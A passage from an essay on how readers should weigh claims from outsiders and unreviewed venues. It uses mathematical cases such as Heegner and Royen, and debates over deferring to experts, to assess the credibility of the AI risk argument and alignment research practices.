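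A person can follow this rule, decline to read a claim and still think it may be right. Out of 892 claims at odds of 1 to 891, one is right on average. It is sensible to read none of them if the correct one is worth less than 8,920 hours, but someone who announced that all 892 are false would, on average, be wrong about one. A person can also bet publicly against a claim without being certain it is false. At these odds, a promise like Aaronson's to pay $200,000 if a proof holds up would cost about $224 on average.

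### Heegner

Kurt Heegner worked in electronics for many years before turning mainly to mathematics around 1933. In *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* (1952, in German), he claimed to have solved a problem dating back to Gauss in 1801. It concerns number systems that extend the ordinary fractions with the square root of a negative number. In nine known such systems, whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, as ordinary whole numbers do. Two mathematicians had proved in 1934 that there could be at most one more, and Heegner claimed that there was none.

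A reviewer for *Zentralblatt*, a journal that reviews mathematical papers, reported Heegner's result in 1954 but said he could not understand the proofs in several places. In 2011, long after other mathematicians had confirmed that Heegner was right, *Zentralblatt* asked Samuel Patterson for a second review. Patterson wrote that the original reviewers for *Zentralblatt* and *Mathematical Reviews* had clearly made no great effort to follow the argument in detail.

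Mathematicians nevertheless came to believe that Heegner's proof was wrong. In *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, Stark (2007) recalls coming across the paper in 1963, while working on his doctorate. That year, people at a conference in Boulder reaffirmed that Heegner was wrong. The usual objection was that he had relied on an unproved conjecture. According to Stark, this was "absolutely false" of the proof, although Heegner did use the conjecture in unrelated parts of the paper.

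Bryan Birch, who later developed Heegner's ideas, had also heard that the paper was wrong before he first saw it in 1966. Birch (2004) says in *Heegner Points* that he didn't decide it was right until the end of 1967, because he first had to read an old textbook by Heinrich Weber and his German wasn't good. By then Stark and Alan Baker had each solved the problem, and Heegner had died, in 1965.

Few people had studied the proof closely, yet eleven years after it appeared a conference could treat it as refuted. Heegner had passed at least one check, since his paper appeared in *Mathematische Zeitschrift*, an established journal. But he had never held a university post, and Birch describes his style as "amateurish and rather mystical". Mathematicians knew little about him, and Patterson, in *The life of Kurt Heegner*, mentions "very imaginative stories" that went round about him. Later accounts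 of his life differ. Birch writes that he had a low-grade post at a school in East Berlin, while Patterson's review describes him as living in considerable poverty after the war with no independent income.

Patterson thinks some of the scepticism was reasonable. Heegner's paper was terse and full of outdated terms, and it relied on a difficult theory whose older literature contained mistakes. But Patterson also suspects that leading German mathematicians would have put more effort into the paper if Heegner had been an established figure.

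The delay in accepting this proof may have been a smaller loss than the neglect of another part of Heegner's paper, since Stark and Baker settled Gauss's problem within about fifteen years. The other part dealt with congruent numbers, which are the areas of right-angled triangles whose sides are whole numbers or fractions. For example, 5 is congruent because the triangle with sides 3/2, 20/3 and 41/6 has an area of 5. Heegner proved that every prime that leaves a remainder of 5 or 7 when divided by 8 is congruent. Birch says that this part was clearly correct but that nobody realised it contained the beginnings of a valuable new method. Mathematicians now call the method's central objects Heegner points. A reader in 1952 who estimated *V* from the Gauss problem alone would have set it too low.

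### Royen

In July 2014 Thomas Royen, a little-known retired German statistician, proved the Gaussian correlation inequality, which specialists had failed to prove for decades. Quanta Magazine's *A Long-Sought Proof, Found and Almost Lost* (2017) explains the inequality using darts that scatter around a bullseye in a bell curve. If two symmetrical shapes without dents are both centred on the bullseye, the probability of a dart hitting both is at least the probability of hitting one multiplied by the probability of hitting the other. The inequality holds in any number of dimensions.

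Royen didn't know LaTeX, the version of TeX most mathematicians use, so he typed the proof in Microsoft Word. He posted it on arXiv and sent it to Donald Richards, a statistician at Pennsylvania State University who had worked on the problem for 30 years. Richards saw at once that Royen had solved it. He helped Royen retype the paper to make it look more professional, but other experts seemed dismissive.

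Mathematicians had some reason to doubt a new proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality, because people had repeatedly announced false ones, including two on arXiv since 2010. Royen's *A simple proof of the Gaussian correlation conjecture* (2014) cites a 2013 paper with "conjecture proof" in its title. In 2015 a colleague sent the mathematician Bo'az Klartag three supposed proofs, one of them Royen's. Klartag checked one of the others, found a mistake and put the rest aside for lack of time. The mistake slightly lowered the base rate of correct proofs, but it had no bearing on whether the argument in Royen's paper was sound.

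Royen made things worse by publishing in the *Far East Journal of Theoretical Statistics*, which few experts had heard of and whose website listed him as an editor. He had no career to advance and didn't want to wait for a top journal. Most specialists kept ignoring the proof until December 2015, when Latała and Matlak (2015), in *Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality*, reorganised it, added missing details and credited him with the first complete proof they knew of. A statistician at an institute 65 miles from Royen's old university didn't hear about it until July 2016.

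Aaronson's list wouldn't have helped Royen much, even though it doesn't consider who wrote a paper. He didn't use TeX, and his techniques probably looked too weak, because he used only classic methods and specialists expected a proof to need bold new ideas. But his proof filled just a few pages, and experts say any graduate student in statistics could follow it, so it would have taken little time to read, unlike Heegner's paper, which took Birch more than a year, on and off. By the rule above, specialists should have been willing to read Royen's proof even if they thought it very unlikely to be correct.

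### Zhang

Yitang Zhang also failed the author check. He was a lecturer in his fifties at the University of New Hampshire, and hardly anyone in his field knew him. On 17 April 2013 his paper on the twin primes conjecture reached the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The conjecture states that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13.

Zhang made a smaller claim, that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes differ by less than 70 million, and proved it by refining recent work of three established mathematicians. According to Quanta Magazine's *Unheralded Mathematician Bridges the Prime Gap* (2013), the paper's clarity and command of current work set it apart from other grand claims by obscure authors, and the editors fast-tracked it. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Yitang Zhang's Spectacular Mathematical Journey* says that mathematicians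 visiting the Institute refereed the paper and that it was accepted three weeks after submission. The Aperiodical's *"Bounded gaps between primes" by Yitang Zhang now available* (2013) dates the revised manuscript to 16 May and the acceptance to 21 May, nearly five weeks after the paper arrived, which is still very fast for mathematics.

Zhang's paper suggests that a reader who looks at the text can overrule a bad score on its author. The editors could see within minutes that Zhang knew the field, and they had expert referees available.

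### The Bogdanoffs

The brothers Igor and Grichka Bogdanoff, French television presenters, passed checks that Royen failed. They obtained doctorates, and around 2001 they published several papers on the origin of the universe in refereed journals. When more physicists looked at the work in 2002, many judged it worthless.

In the discussion under *What is bunk?*, commenters disagreed about how much the universities were to blame. One wrote that the brothers successfully defended their theses. Another recalled that they got their degrees only eventually and by questionable means, such as substituting publications for a thesis. Neither disputed that physicists with good credentials had approved some of the work.

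The Bogdanoffs' mathematical style probably helped them. Journalists see a page of equations as a reason to take a physics paper seriously, but only a specialist can tell whether the equations mean anything.

### Why these stories don't give an error rate

These four cases became famous because they were unusual, and magazines don't run articles about wrong proofs that specialists ignored. So two false dismissals, one success and one bad author let through don't show that screens fail most of the time.

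Measuring the share of right claims that a screen discards would require knowing about all the right claims, including those that remain unread. Mathematicians know that Heegner was right because Stark, Birch and others went back to his paper. If nobody had, he would look the same today as people who were wrong. The share of discarded claims that are right is no easier to measure, because that also requires a count of the wrong ones, and few people keep records of the letters they throw away. arXiv's figures only measure agreement with its moderators, so they don't provide either share.

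Bad work that gets accepted also mostly goes unnoticed. A commenter on Constantin's post pointed out that the overwhelming majority of research gets no scrutiny beyond peer review and a thesis defence. Physicists looked hard at the Bogdanoffs' papers only after they became notorious, so many obscure papers could be just as bad.

A screen's error rate also depends on how strictly the reader uses it. With the same invented figures, four independent checks would each fail 30% of right claims and 90% of wrong ones. A reader who discards only claims that fail all four would lose fewer than 1% of the right ones, but would still have to read about a third of the wrong ones. A reader who discards every claim that fails even one check would remove practically all the wrong ones, along with 76% of the right ones. The first reader would keep Heegner's claim because he published in a good journal, while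 the second would discard it for failing another check.

### After someone has read the argument

Everything so far concerns claims the reader hasn't assessed, while Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about what happens once the reader has assessed them. He imagines Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, each making a surprising statement about rocks. If they give no reasons, a listener should believe Barry far more readily. If both then present equally good and complete technical arguments, and the references check out, Barry keeps at most a minor advantage.

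Yudkowsky's explanation is the one he gave for the sprinkler. If a statement is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come to believe it because of those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist. Someone who has examined the arguments no longer needs the sign:

P(true | argument and expert opinion) = P(true | argument)

In probability terms, the argument *screens off* the expert's opinion. The same should apply to an odd venue or a manuscript in Microsoft Word. Once Richards had followed Royen's proof, he could learn nothing more from the typeface about whether the proof was right.

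The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, used this idea to defend the AI risk argument against a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) sorts his objections into 11 "inside-view" ones about the reasoning and 11 "outside-view" ones, such as that the idea resembles a religion or attracts people with grandiose hopes. MIRI writes that surface appearances "are genuinely useful, but only to a point". It accepts that readers should lower their confidence in an idea that looks crankish. But if one person who looks like a crank has good arguments and another doesn't, a listener who has heard both can largely forget how they looked.

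MIRI also distrusts outside-view objections because they can work against true claims as well as false ones. If one clown says that 2 + 2 = 4 and another says that 2 + 2 = 5, calling them clowns works equally well against both, so the insult has a likelihood ratio of 1. Showing that a statement implies 0 = 1 works only against the second clown. MIRI's other example is Norman Borlaug, the agricultural scientist whose crops it credits with saving a billion lives. If he had predicted this in advance, people could have rejected the prediction because almost nobody achieves such a thing.

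The clown example is sound, but the one about Borlaug is weaker. A low base rate helps a listener decide how much further evidence to ask for, and Borlaug could have supplied some by showing people his wheat. It can't identify the one person who will save a billion lives, and it isn't meant to. MIRI also had an obvious interest in getting readers to look past appearances, though by its own argument that interest is no reason to reject the point.

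Yudkowsky himself put several limits on the idea. The listener must be able to understand the technical case, since otherwise the arguments are "just impressive noises". An expert is more likely to know about any opposing evidence that the speaker left out. Unless an argument is pure mathematics, judging a step may take intuitions that come only from decades of experience. In a comment, he said that on global warming, people do worse by trying to check all the evidence themselves than by deciding which authority to trust. Another commenter objected that people seldom present a full technical case, and that the arguments they give are often a small part of what convinced them.

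### Readers who can't tell good arguments from bad ones

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013, the blogger Scott Alexander considers a reader who follows an argument, finds it convincing and still has no reason to believe it. He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around a series of cosmic catastrophes. The book seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously correct that he couldn't believe he had fallen for Velikovsky. The replies to the rebuttals changed his mind again, and this went on for several more rounds.

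Alexander escaped this by reading other cranks. Several were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. They variously explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor strike. Since most of these theories had to be wrong and all of them had seemed practically proven, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He decided to believe the professors and ignore arguments against them, however good they sounded. He calls this *epistemic learned helplessness*.

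Such a reader finds false arguments as convincing as true ones, so his being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule. If the odds that the claim is right were 1 to 891 before he read it, they are still 1 to 891 after the ten hours, and he has only the appearances to go on.

A specialist is better placed to judge an argument, but she may still need to consider appearances. Suppose she finds 95% of right arguments convincing and only 1% of wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 95. If failed checks have put the odds of a claim at 1 to 891 and the argument then convinces her, the odds rise to 95 to 891, which is still only about a 10% chance of being right. Without any checks, the same claim would have started at 1 to 99 and would now have a 49% chance. The failed checks therefore make a large difference even after she has accepted the argument. They stop mattering only when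 reading the argument nearly settles the question, as when several mathematicians have gone through a short proof line by line.

Yudkowsky and Alexander therefore disagree less than they seem to, since each has a different reader in mind. The harder problem is that people don't know which kind they are. A later commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that people who listen to popular cranks wrongly believe they understand the technical arguments. A single flaw can make an argument fail, and someone who has followed most of the argument may easily have missed the flawed part. Alexander found a good way to test himself, by reading several persuasive authors who couldn't all be right and noticing how many convinced him.

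Alexander didn't want everyone to behave as he did about ancient history, and he trusted his own judgment on most subjects. He was glad that some people never learn this helplessness, because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong, though he thought they were also more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths.

The AI risk argument is harder to check than Royen's proof, because it is mostly in ordinary prose and no one can test it by letting a catastrophe happen. MIRI acknowledged in its reply that people who study such risks have to rely especially on abstract argument. A reader who finds the AI risk argument convincing has learned something, but less than Richards learned from a few pages of statistics. How much less depends on how often that reader has believed similar arguments that turned out to be wrong.

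## Outsider authors and unreviewed venues

A writer passes the author check if they have studied a relevant subject to an advanced level and work at a university or research institution. A text passes the venue check if an established publisher printed it after specialists reviewed it.

Both checks are somewhat related to error. People who train in a subject make its common mistakes early, in front of teachers who recognise them. A first-year physics student who sketches a perpetual-motion machine soon learns which law it breaks. Someone with a research post can also try an idea on colleagues before publishing it.

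Reviewers catch some of the mistakes that remain. As an example with invented numbers, suppose they stop half of all drafts with a serious error and pass every sound one. If 60% of trained authors' drafts are sound, then 75% of those that pass are sound. If only 10% of untrained authors' drafts are sound, review raises the share to 18%. Reviewers would have to catch about 96% of the untrained authors' bad drafts to raise it to 75%.

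These benefits depend on someone already knowing the common mistakes. Someone who took a doctorate in AI around 2001 learned to build systems that planned routes or recognised speech. The degree included little about how a machine more capable than people would pursue its goals, because no such machine existed and few people studied the question.

### Scores for the six early texts

The table shows a partial pass when an author had the training but no academic post, or when editors chose a text but it is unclear how closely anyone else reviewed it.

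| Text | Training and post | Publisher | Reviewed first? | Author check | Venue check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Doctorate in mathematics; research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory | Academic Press, in a series of survey volumes | By editors; outside review unclear | Pass | Partial |
| Yudkowsky (2001) | Self-taught, no degree; worked at the Singularity Institute, which he co-founded | The institute itself | No | Fail | Fail |
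| Omohundro (2008) | Doctorate in physics; former computer science professor who ran his own company | IOS Press, in conference proceedings | By the organisers; depth unclear | Partial | Partial |
| Yudkowsky (2008) | As in 2001 | Oxford University Press, in an edited volume | By the editors, including Bostrom; outside review unclear | Fail | Partial |
| Chalmers (2010) | Doctorate in philosophy and cognitive science; professor of philosophy | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | The journal uses peer review | Pass | Pass |
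| Bostrom (2014) | Doctorate in philosophy; professor at Oxford | Oxford University Press | The press consults outside readers | Pass | Pass |

Good, Chalmers and Bostrom all held academic posts, while Yudkowsky was self-taught and worked for an organisation he had helped to set up. A reader who relied on the author check would have rejected both of Yudkowsky's texts and kept at least three of the other four. But the three authors who clearly pass are a statistician and two philosophers, none of them an AI researcher by trade. Omohundro, who had worked on machine learning, had the most relevant technical background of the five, but he scores lower because he had left his university.

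The author check would therefore not have hidden the AI risk argument for long, even from a reader who insisted on an Oxford philosopher. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Bostrom popularised the paperclip maximiser in a philosophy paper in 2003, two years after *Creating Friendly AI*. The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them.

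The same article traces modern work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, back to Yudkowsky. It describes established academics bringing the subject to machine learning researchers over the following decade or so. If that history is right, strict readers benefited from other people's willingness to read a self-taught author first.

### Who counts as an expert on AI risk

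Whether someone is an outsider is hard to judge when the field doesn't exist yet. Nobody could have taken a degree in AI safety in 2001. In 2021, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* still described AI safety as a nascent research community with no independent conference, although workshops on it had become regular events at the large AI conferences.

Researchers still disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that includes any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that it conflicts with how researchers and organisations in the field talk. The definition affects whose views count as expert opinion in the field. This broad one includes people who study biased hiring software, many of whom have no particular interest in the risk of losing control of advanced AI. If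 the field includes only people who work on that risk, almost everyone in it will already think the danger deserves attention.

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy classifies the people who doubt the AI risk argument and gives reasons for discounting several kinds. He calls some of them non-experts, including well-known atheists, web developers and psychologists. He writes that people with cancer listen to oncologists and ignore the opinions of lawyers, and that the opinions of people without formal training in AI safety should likewise carry little weight.

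He calls most AI researchers "wrong experts" because knowing a branch of AI, such as computer vision, doesn't make them experts on safety. Similarly, someone may know all about the cement in a building and nothing about where to put the emergency exits.

The comparison with cement is partly fair, because a person can be very good at training neural networks without having thought much about what such networks might do in thirty years. But outsiders can judge specialists in emergency exits by whether people get out when buildings catch fire. In 2021 AI safety researchers had no comparable record with machines more capable than people.

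Yampolskiy's rule also lets proponents of the argument choose their own judges. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers consider the argument and 50 find it convincing. If 45 of those 50 move into AI safety, along with 5 unconvinced colleagues who like the technical problems, a survey of safety researchers would show 90% agreement, even though only 5% of those who considered the argument accepted it. For much the same reason, parapsychologists are more likely than other psychologists to believe in telepathy.

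The 5% wouldn't settle the matter either, because many of the other 950 may have given the argument only a minute's thought. It would help to know how many people studied the argument carefully before forming a view, and how many of them accepted it, but nobody seems to have those numbers.

Yampolskiy relies on a consensus among AI safety researchers when he writes about "AI risk denial". Yet he dismisses the objection that most AI researchers aren't worried by saying that 2 + 2 would not equal 5 even if every mathematician believed it. That reply is correct, but it applies equally to the consensus he relies on. His rule about formal training would also count against Yudkowsky, who had none in any subject.

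One of Yampolskiy's examples is an exception to Chalmers's complaint that specialists had ignored the subject. In 2009, a year before Chalmers published his article, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society for AI researchers, asked a panel to consider worries about losing control of intelligent machines. The panel reviewed earlier writing on an intelligence explosion and reported overall scepticism about the prospect of one and of a large-scale loss of control. The passage Yampolskiy quotes gives the panel's attitude but not its reasons, so readers can't use it to find a mistake in Good or Omohundro.

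He also argues that people whose salaries, funding and stock options depend on AI cannot judge its dangers impartially, and he compares them to the tobacco and oil industries. The point is reasonable, but it also applies to people who work on AI safety, who need donors to believe in the danger. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with the arrival of transformative AI, according to Transformer, which says Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder.

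A better approach is to choose different judges for different premises. Machine learning researchers are good judges of how fast systems improve and what limits them. Economists know about growth and competition between firms, philosophers have long studied whether intelligence brings good values, and computer security specialists know how well people contain a clever opponent. None of them is an expert on the whole argument. A proponent can't reasonably dismiss security specialists as the wrong experts if they reject the premise about containment, but a famous computer vision researcher's rejection of the premise about values carries no special weight.

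### Gregory Lewis on expert reactions

Readers can judge a person by their track record instead of their credentials. If self-taught people have often been right where specialists were wrong, their lack of a degree should worry readers less. People around Less Wrong, who call themselves rationalists, have sometimes claimed such a record.

Gregory Lewis disputed the claim in 2017 on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good. He thought people should usually defer to experts, and that regularly betting against them makes sense only if expert groups are badly wrong fairly often and the person betting can tell when. A run of successes would be the best evidence for this, but Lewis saw "one big win (re. AI), yet little else".

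He also said that when specialists look at the rationalists' answers to questions in their own field, they are "usually very unimpressed, even if they're sympathetic to the view themselves". He mentioned free will, animal consciousness and quantum mechanics. As an atheist, he agreed with the rationalists about God but found their case rudimentary compared with the debate among philosophers.

Lewis's most detailed example was decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Researchers at MIRI had developed their own version, and their supporters thought academics simply hadn't heard of it. Lewis replied that several academic decision theorists had attended MIRI workshops or read the work, and that their reactions ranged from lukewarm to scathing. He admitted he was not a decision theorist and had not examined MIRI's theory.

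One objector said the claim didn't match his experience of talking to physicists, and asked for better evidence. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, thought new ideas can take decades to spread from one field to another, so a cool reception shows little. He also saw no reason to assume that sophisticated arguments are more often true. Carl Shulman, a researcher who knew Yudkowsky's work well, credited him with several striking successes but thought he overestimated how often institutions are broken. On quantum mechanics, Shulman thought Yudkowsky had found out what physicists on each side say and why, but he hadn't seen him do the same on nutrition.

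Lewis gave his impressions, not survey data, so it is hard to know how typical these experts were. Even if he was right, an expert can be unimpressed by an essay that isn't wrong, because it argues clumsily for a sound conclusion or repeats what the field already knows. He also made an exception for AI, the one subject that matters here. By a win he presumably meant that other people had come to take the subject seriously, which isn't the same as having got it right.

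He also suggested that the rationalist approach seems especially persuasive to people without expertise in the subject, which is more troubling for the AI risk argument. A reader with no background in AI who finds Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter convincing can't rule out that their lack of expertise is the reason.

### Ben Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's forecasts

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, looked at the record of one person. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, was reacting to Yudkowsky's recent public statements that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this view out of respect for its author. He listed old forecasts that he considered dramatic and overconfident:

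- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology able to destroy the planet would arrive no later than 2010. He expected human extinction unless superintelligence came first.
- In 2001 he apparently thought that his own small team could build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".
- In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement having some deep insights and writing an AI that could improve itself, without much computing power. Garfinkel thinks this looks very unlikely now that progress has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data.

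Garfinkel added that Yudkowsky treated his early arguments about AI risk as closer to decisive than they were and had not acknowledged his mixed record. He concluded that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky's estimates more than to those of other smart people who have thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate of the risk this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. He recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments and thought some people dismissed him too easily for lacking traditional credentials.

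He described his examples as cherry-picked and warned that a fuller list would look better. A commenter under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* still disliked the title because it promised a balanced assessment of how much to defer, while the text listed only bad examples. Commenters also disagreed about whether such old forecasts were fair evidence. One argument for using them is that people can only score a forecast once its date has passed.

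The AI researcher Richard Ngo made the strongest reply. He thought most people who work on a new subject avoid a record like Yudkowsky's only by never making a big claim, and wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident. He proposed correcting for that but still giving Yudkowsky's general outlook considerable weight, because very few people come up with important new ideas.

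Ngo illustrated this with an organisation whose value depends on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are right. Suppose Yudkowsky puts their probability at 90% and Ngo puts it at 10%. Ngo halves the first figure to allow for overconfidence, gives the result 30% of the weight and keeps 70% for his own view:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

The organisation then looks about twice as valuable as it would on Ngo's view alone. He considered a factor of two small in a field where everything else is so uncertain.

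Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the differences could be far larger. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, as he took Yudkowsky to believe, preventing an engineered pandemic from ending humanity helps in only one future out of 10,000, compared with more than half if the chance is below 50%. The exact probability therefore matters a great deal to a funder dividing money between AI and biosecurity.

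Ngo and Garfinkel were partly answering different questions. Ngo was mainly interested in whose ideas to take seriously, and Garfinkel said he didn't dispute that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative. Under the rule about *p* and *V*, someone deciding what to read can put up with an author who is often wrong if the good ideas are valuable enough. Garfinkel's list matters more to someone who has no time to study the argument and wants to know how worried to be.

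Garfinkel later posted corrections at the top of the discussion. He now considered his main claim "importantly under-supported", because he had shown that Yudkowsky made bad forecasts without weighing them against Yudkowsky's long experience of the subject. He said he would either defend the claim properly or offer the list only as some evidence about reliability. He also said he should have explained how he found his examples. He had tried to name the prediction behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and used the ones that came to mind.

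He would make two smaller changes. He wanted to say only that nobody in the 2000s had good enough arguments to be very confident of a sudden jump in AI progress. He might also drop an example about "coherence arguments", which draw conclusions about AI from a theorem on rational choice, because commenters had suggested a kinder reading of what Yudkowsky meant.

Garfinkel still thought the record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. When someone compared the nanotechnology forecast to a foolish school essay, he answered that most young people who write foolish essays don't go on to found an organisation and spend years working on the danger. He also denied that pioneers are automatically the best judges of their own ideas, since an idea's first champion may have been too confident before the evidence came in and may by now be attached to it.

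A track record is better evidence about a particular person than a degree is, but it takes much longer to examine. Garfinkel had read years of old papers, blog posts and mailing lists. A track record also has to be compared with other people's. He did not examine the academics' records in the same way, and doing so would have counted against at least one of them. Good, who had a doctorate, wrote in 1965 that people would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

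### Research inside a closed circle

Both the author check and the venue check apply to the institutions that grew up around the AI risk argument. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how people in this field recruit one another and decide what they know, looking at online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They call these people an *epistemic community*, a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They argue that to evaluate the community's factual claims, outsiders need to understand how those claims mix with its moral convictions.

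They illustrate this with an imaginary student. She joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds forums that discuss AI, uses them to help choose her career, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety research on the same forums. Nothing in the story suggests that her beliefs are false, since cancer researchers also share values and recruit students. But if she and twenty friends tell a journalist that they are worried about AI, the journalist has heard far fewer than twenty-one independent opinions.

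Transformer raises similar worries about the researchers who study these risks now. Many of them know one another, live in London or around San Francisco, take money from the same few donors and publish on Less Wrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Even authors who work on alignment professionally have to win the trust of existing members to join the Forum. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from this circle reinvent existing methods because they pay little attention to the established conferences.

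The researchers give several reasons for not publishing in peer-reviewed venues. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked people outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy. The first answer is the worrying one, because people who have talked only to colleagues haven't heard from anyone who finds the whole approach strange.

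Krueger says that until quite recently, most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". So for years, researchers who avoided journals may have had good reason to expect a poor reception there.

The founders of the Alignment Forum hoped online comments could be a faster and more thorough form of peer review. That could work for a prose argument, which dozens of people may read within a day, but it works less well for experiments. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, a discussion of how to review such work properly, one participant doubted that forum reviewers would engage with the details, because typical commenters don't know enough machine learning to judge them.

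### Ten papers without independent verification

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University looked for five features in ten alignment papers. Nine of the papers discussed their limitations substantively. None cited an outside check on its central claim, whether an independent replication, an audit or an attempt to break the system.

Navaie scored only ten papers, and he did so alone. With none out of ten, the usual calculation still allows a true share as high as about 28%. At that share, a random sample of ten would contain no such paper about 4% of the time. He plans a larger study of at least thirty papers, with a second person scoring them.

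Even with a larger sample, the measure would miss most replications, because other people usually replicate a result after it appears, too late for the original paper to cite them. Navaie also reports no matching figure for other AI papers, which might do no better. His pilot is therefore weak evidence that outside verification is rare before publication, and it offers little evidence about whether anyone verifies the results afterwards.

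Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, with a scoring guide for journals, funders and laboratories. Under the code, researchers would seek independent verification and state explicitly what remains uncertain. It also includes graded levels of disclosure for dangerous or commercially secret results. Navaie says that following the code would make the evidence easier for others to inspect, but wouldn't prove any AI system safe. He wants people to examine each safety claim as though it were false, because an alignment researcher has to show that something disastrous won't happen, and a good average result doesn't show that.

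The organisers of *An Alignment Journal* have also announced plans for a more traditional venue, a peer-reviewed journal on AI alignment, and called peer review "a crucial public good". Donors will fund it, and its advisers include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, and Marcus Hutter of DeepMind. To supply outside criticism, it will need reviewers who don't already share the authors' assumptions.

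### arXiv asks for peer review

While safety researchers were moving away from journals, arXiv's computer science section began requiring peer review for review articles, which survey other people's research, and position papers, which argue for a point of view. arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (31 October 2025) that the section would consider these papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them.

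arXiv had received a flood of these papers, many of them written with language models. 404 Media quotes arXiv as complaining that they were "little more than annotated bibliographies". Authors now have to show proof of acceptance, and The Decoder reports that arXiv will probably reject papers without it. Ordinary research papers don't need prior review.

Most of the six early texts read more like position papers than research reports. If Yudkowsky submitted *Creating Friendly AI* to the computer science section today as a position paper, arXiv would reject it. Omohundro's paper might get in, because a conference had accepted it. The rule applies regardless of reputation, so arXiv would also reject an unreviewed essay by a well-known professor.

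arXiv went further in January 2026, when it stopped accepting a first-time author's university email address in place of an endorsement. In both cases arXiv has stopped treating an academic job as sufficient evidence of care, presumably because people with academic jobs also use language models. It can also suspend authors for a year if their papers contain unchecked machine output, such as references to papers that don't exist, according to CERN Courier (2026). An invented reference is better evidence of carelessness than a missing degree, and anyone can look for it.

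The new rule changes what readers can infer from a survey or essay being posted outside arXiv. The Stanford Digital Repository, run by the university's library, has invited Stanford authors to post such work there. Readers who apply Aaronson's suspicion of papers outside arXiv to this work would penalise people for following arXiv's own policy.

### Results on company websites

Some of the most capable AI systems belong to companies, and the people who study them often publish on preprint servers or their employer's website. Checking the venue barely changed the odds for the outsider in the invented example, and it is now similarly uninformative for many insiders in AI. If good and bad papers both come out first without review, a reader learns little from the fact that a paper isn't in a journal.

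Companies do review their own papers, but for other purposes. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts, and said that most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look. Another former researcher there said claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. These are two people's accounts of one company, but if they are accurate, the company may have held back some results.

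The venue still gives a clue to who could have found a mistake. If a company posts a mathematical proof on its website, any competent mathematician can check it, so the venue hardly matters. If the company reports an experiment on a model that only its own staff can use, outsiders can read the description but can't repeat the work. A journal's reviewers would be in much the same position unless the company gave them access. For such a result, a report from an independent group with access to the model is better evidence than publication in a journal.

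By that standard, *Creating Friendly AI*, the only text in the table to fail the venue check outright, was easier to examine than many laboratory results are today. It contained no secret data and described no private machine. Anyone with an internet connection in 2001 could have read the whole argument and objected to it, although reading it would have taken several evenings.

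## Extraordinary claims

The size of the claim counts heavily against the AI risk argument, since few claims are larger than the end of the human race. But people may call a claim extraordinary because it would have enormous consequences, because its author claims to be enormously important, or because it is improbable given what is known now, and only the last of these directly lowers the odds that it is true.

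The size of a claim's consequences doesn't determine how plausible it is. Hardly any scientist doubts that a ten-kilometre asteroid would kill most people if it hit the Earth. If a stranger says that a fair coin landed heads forty times in a row, he is almost certainly wrong, even though the claim has no important consequences.

Large consequences raise *V*, the value of finding out whether a claim is right, and so make the claim more worth reading. Claims with large consequences also get more attention, which attracts people who exaggerate, so letters about the end of the world are probably wrong more often than letters about beetles. A reader can allow for this by starting from a lower base rate, but shouldn't then mark the claim down again because its consequences are large.

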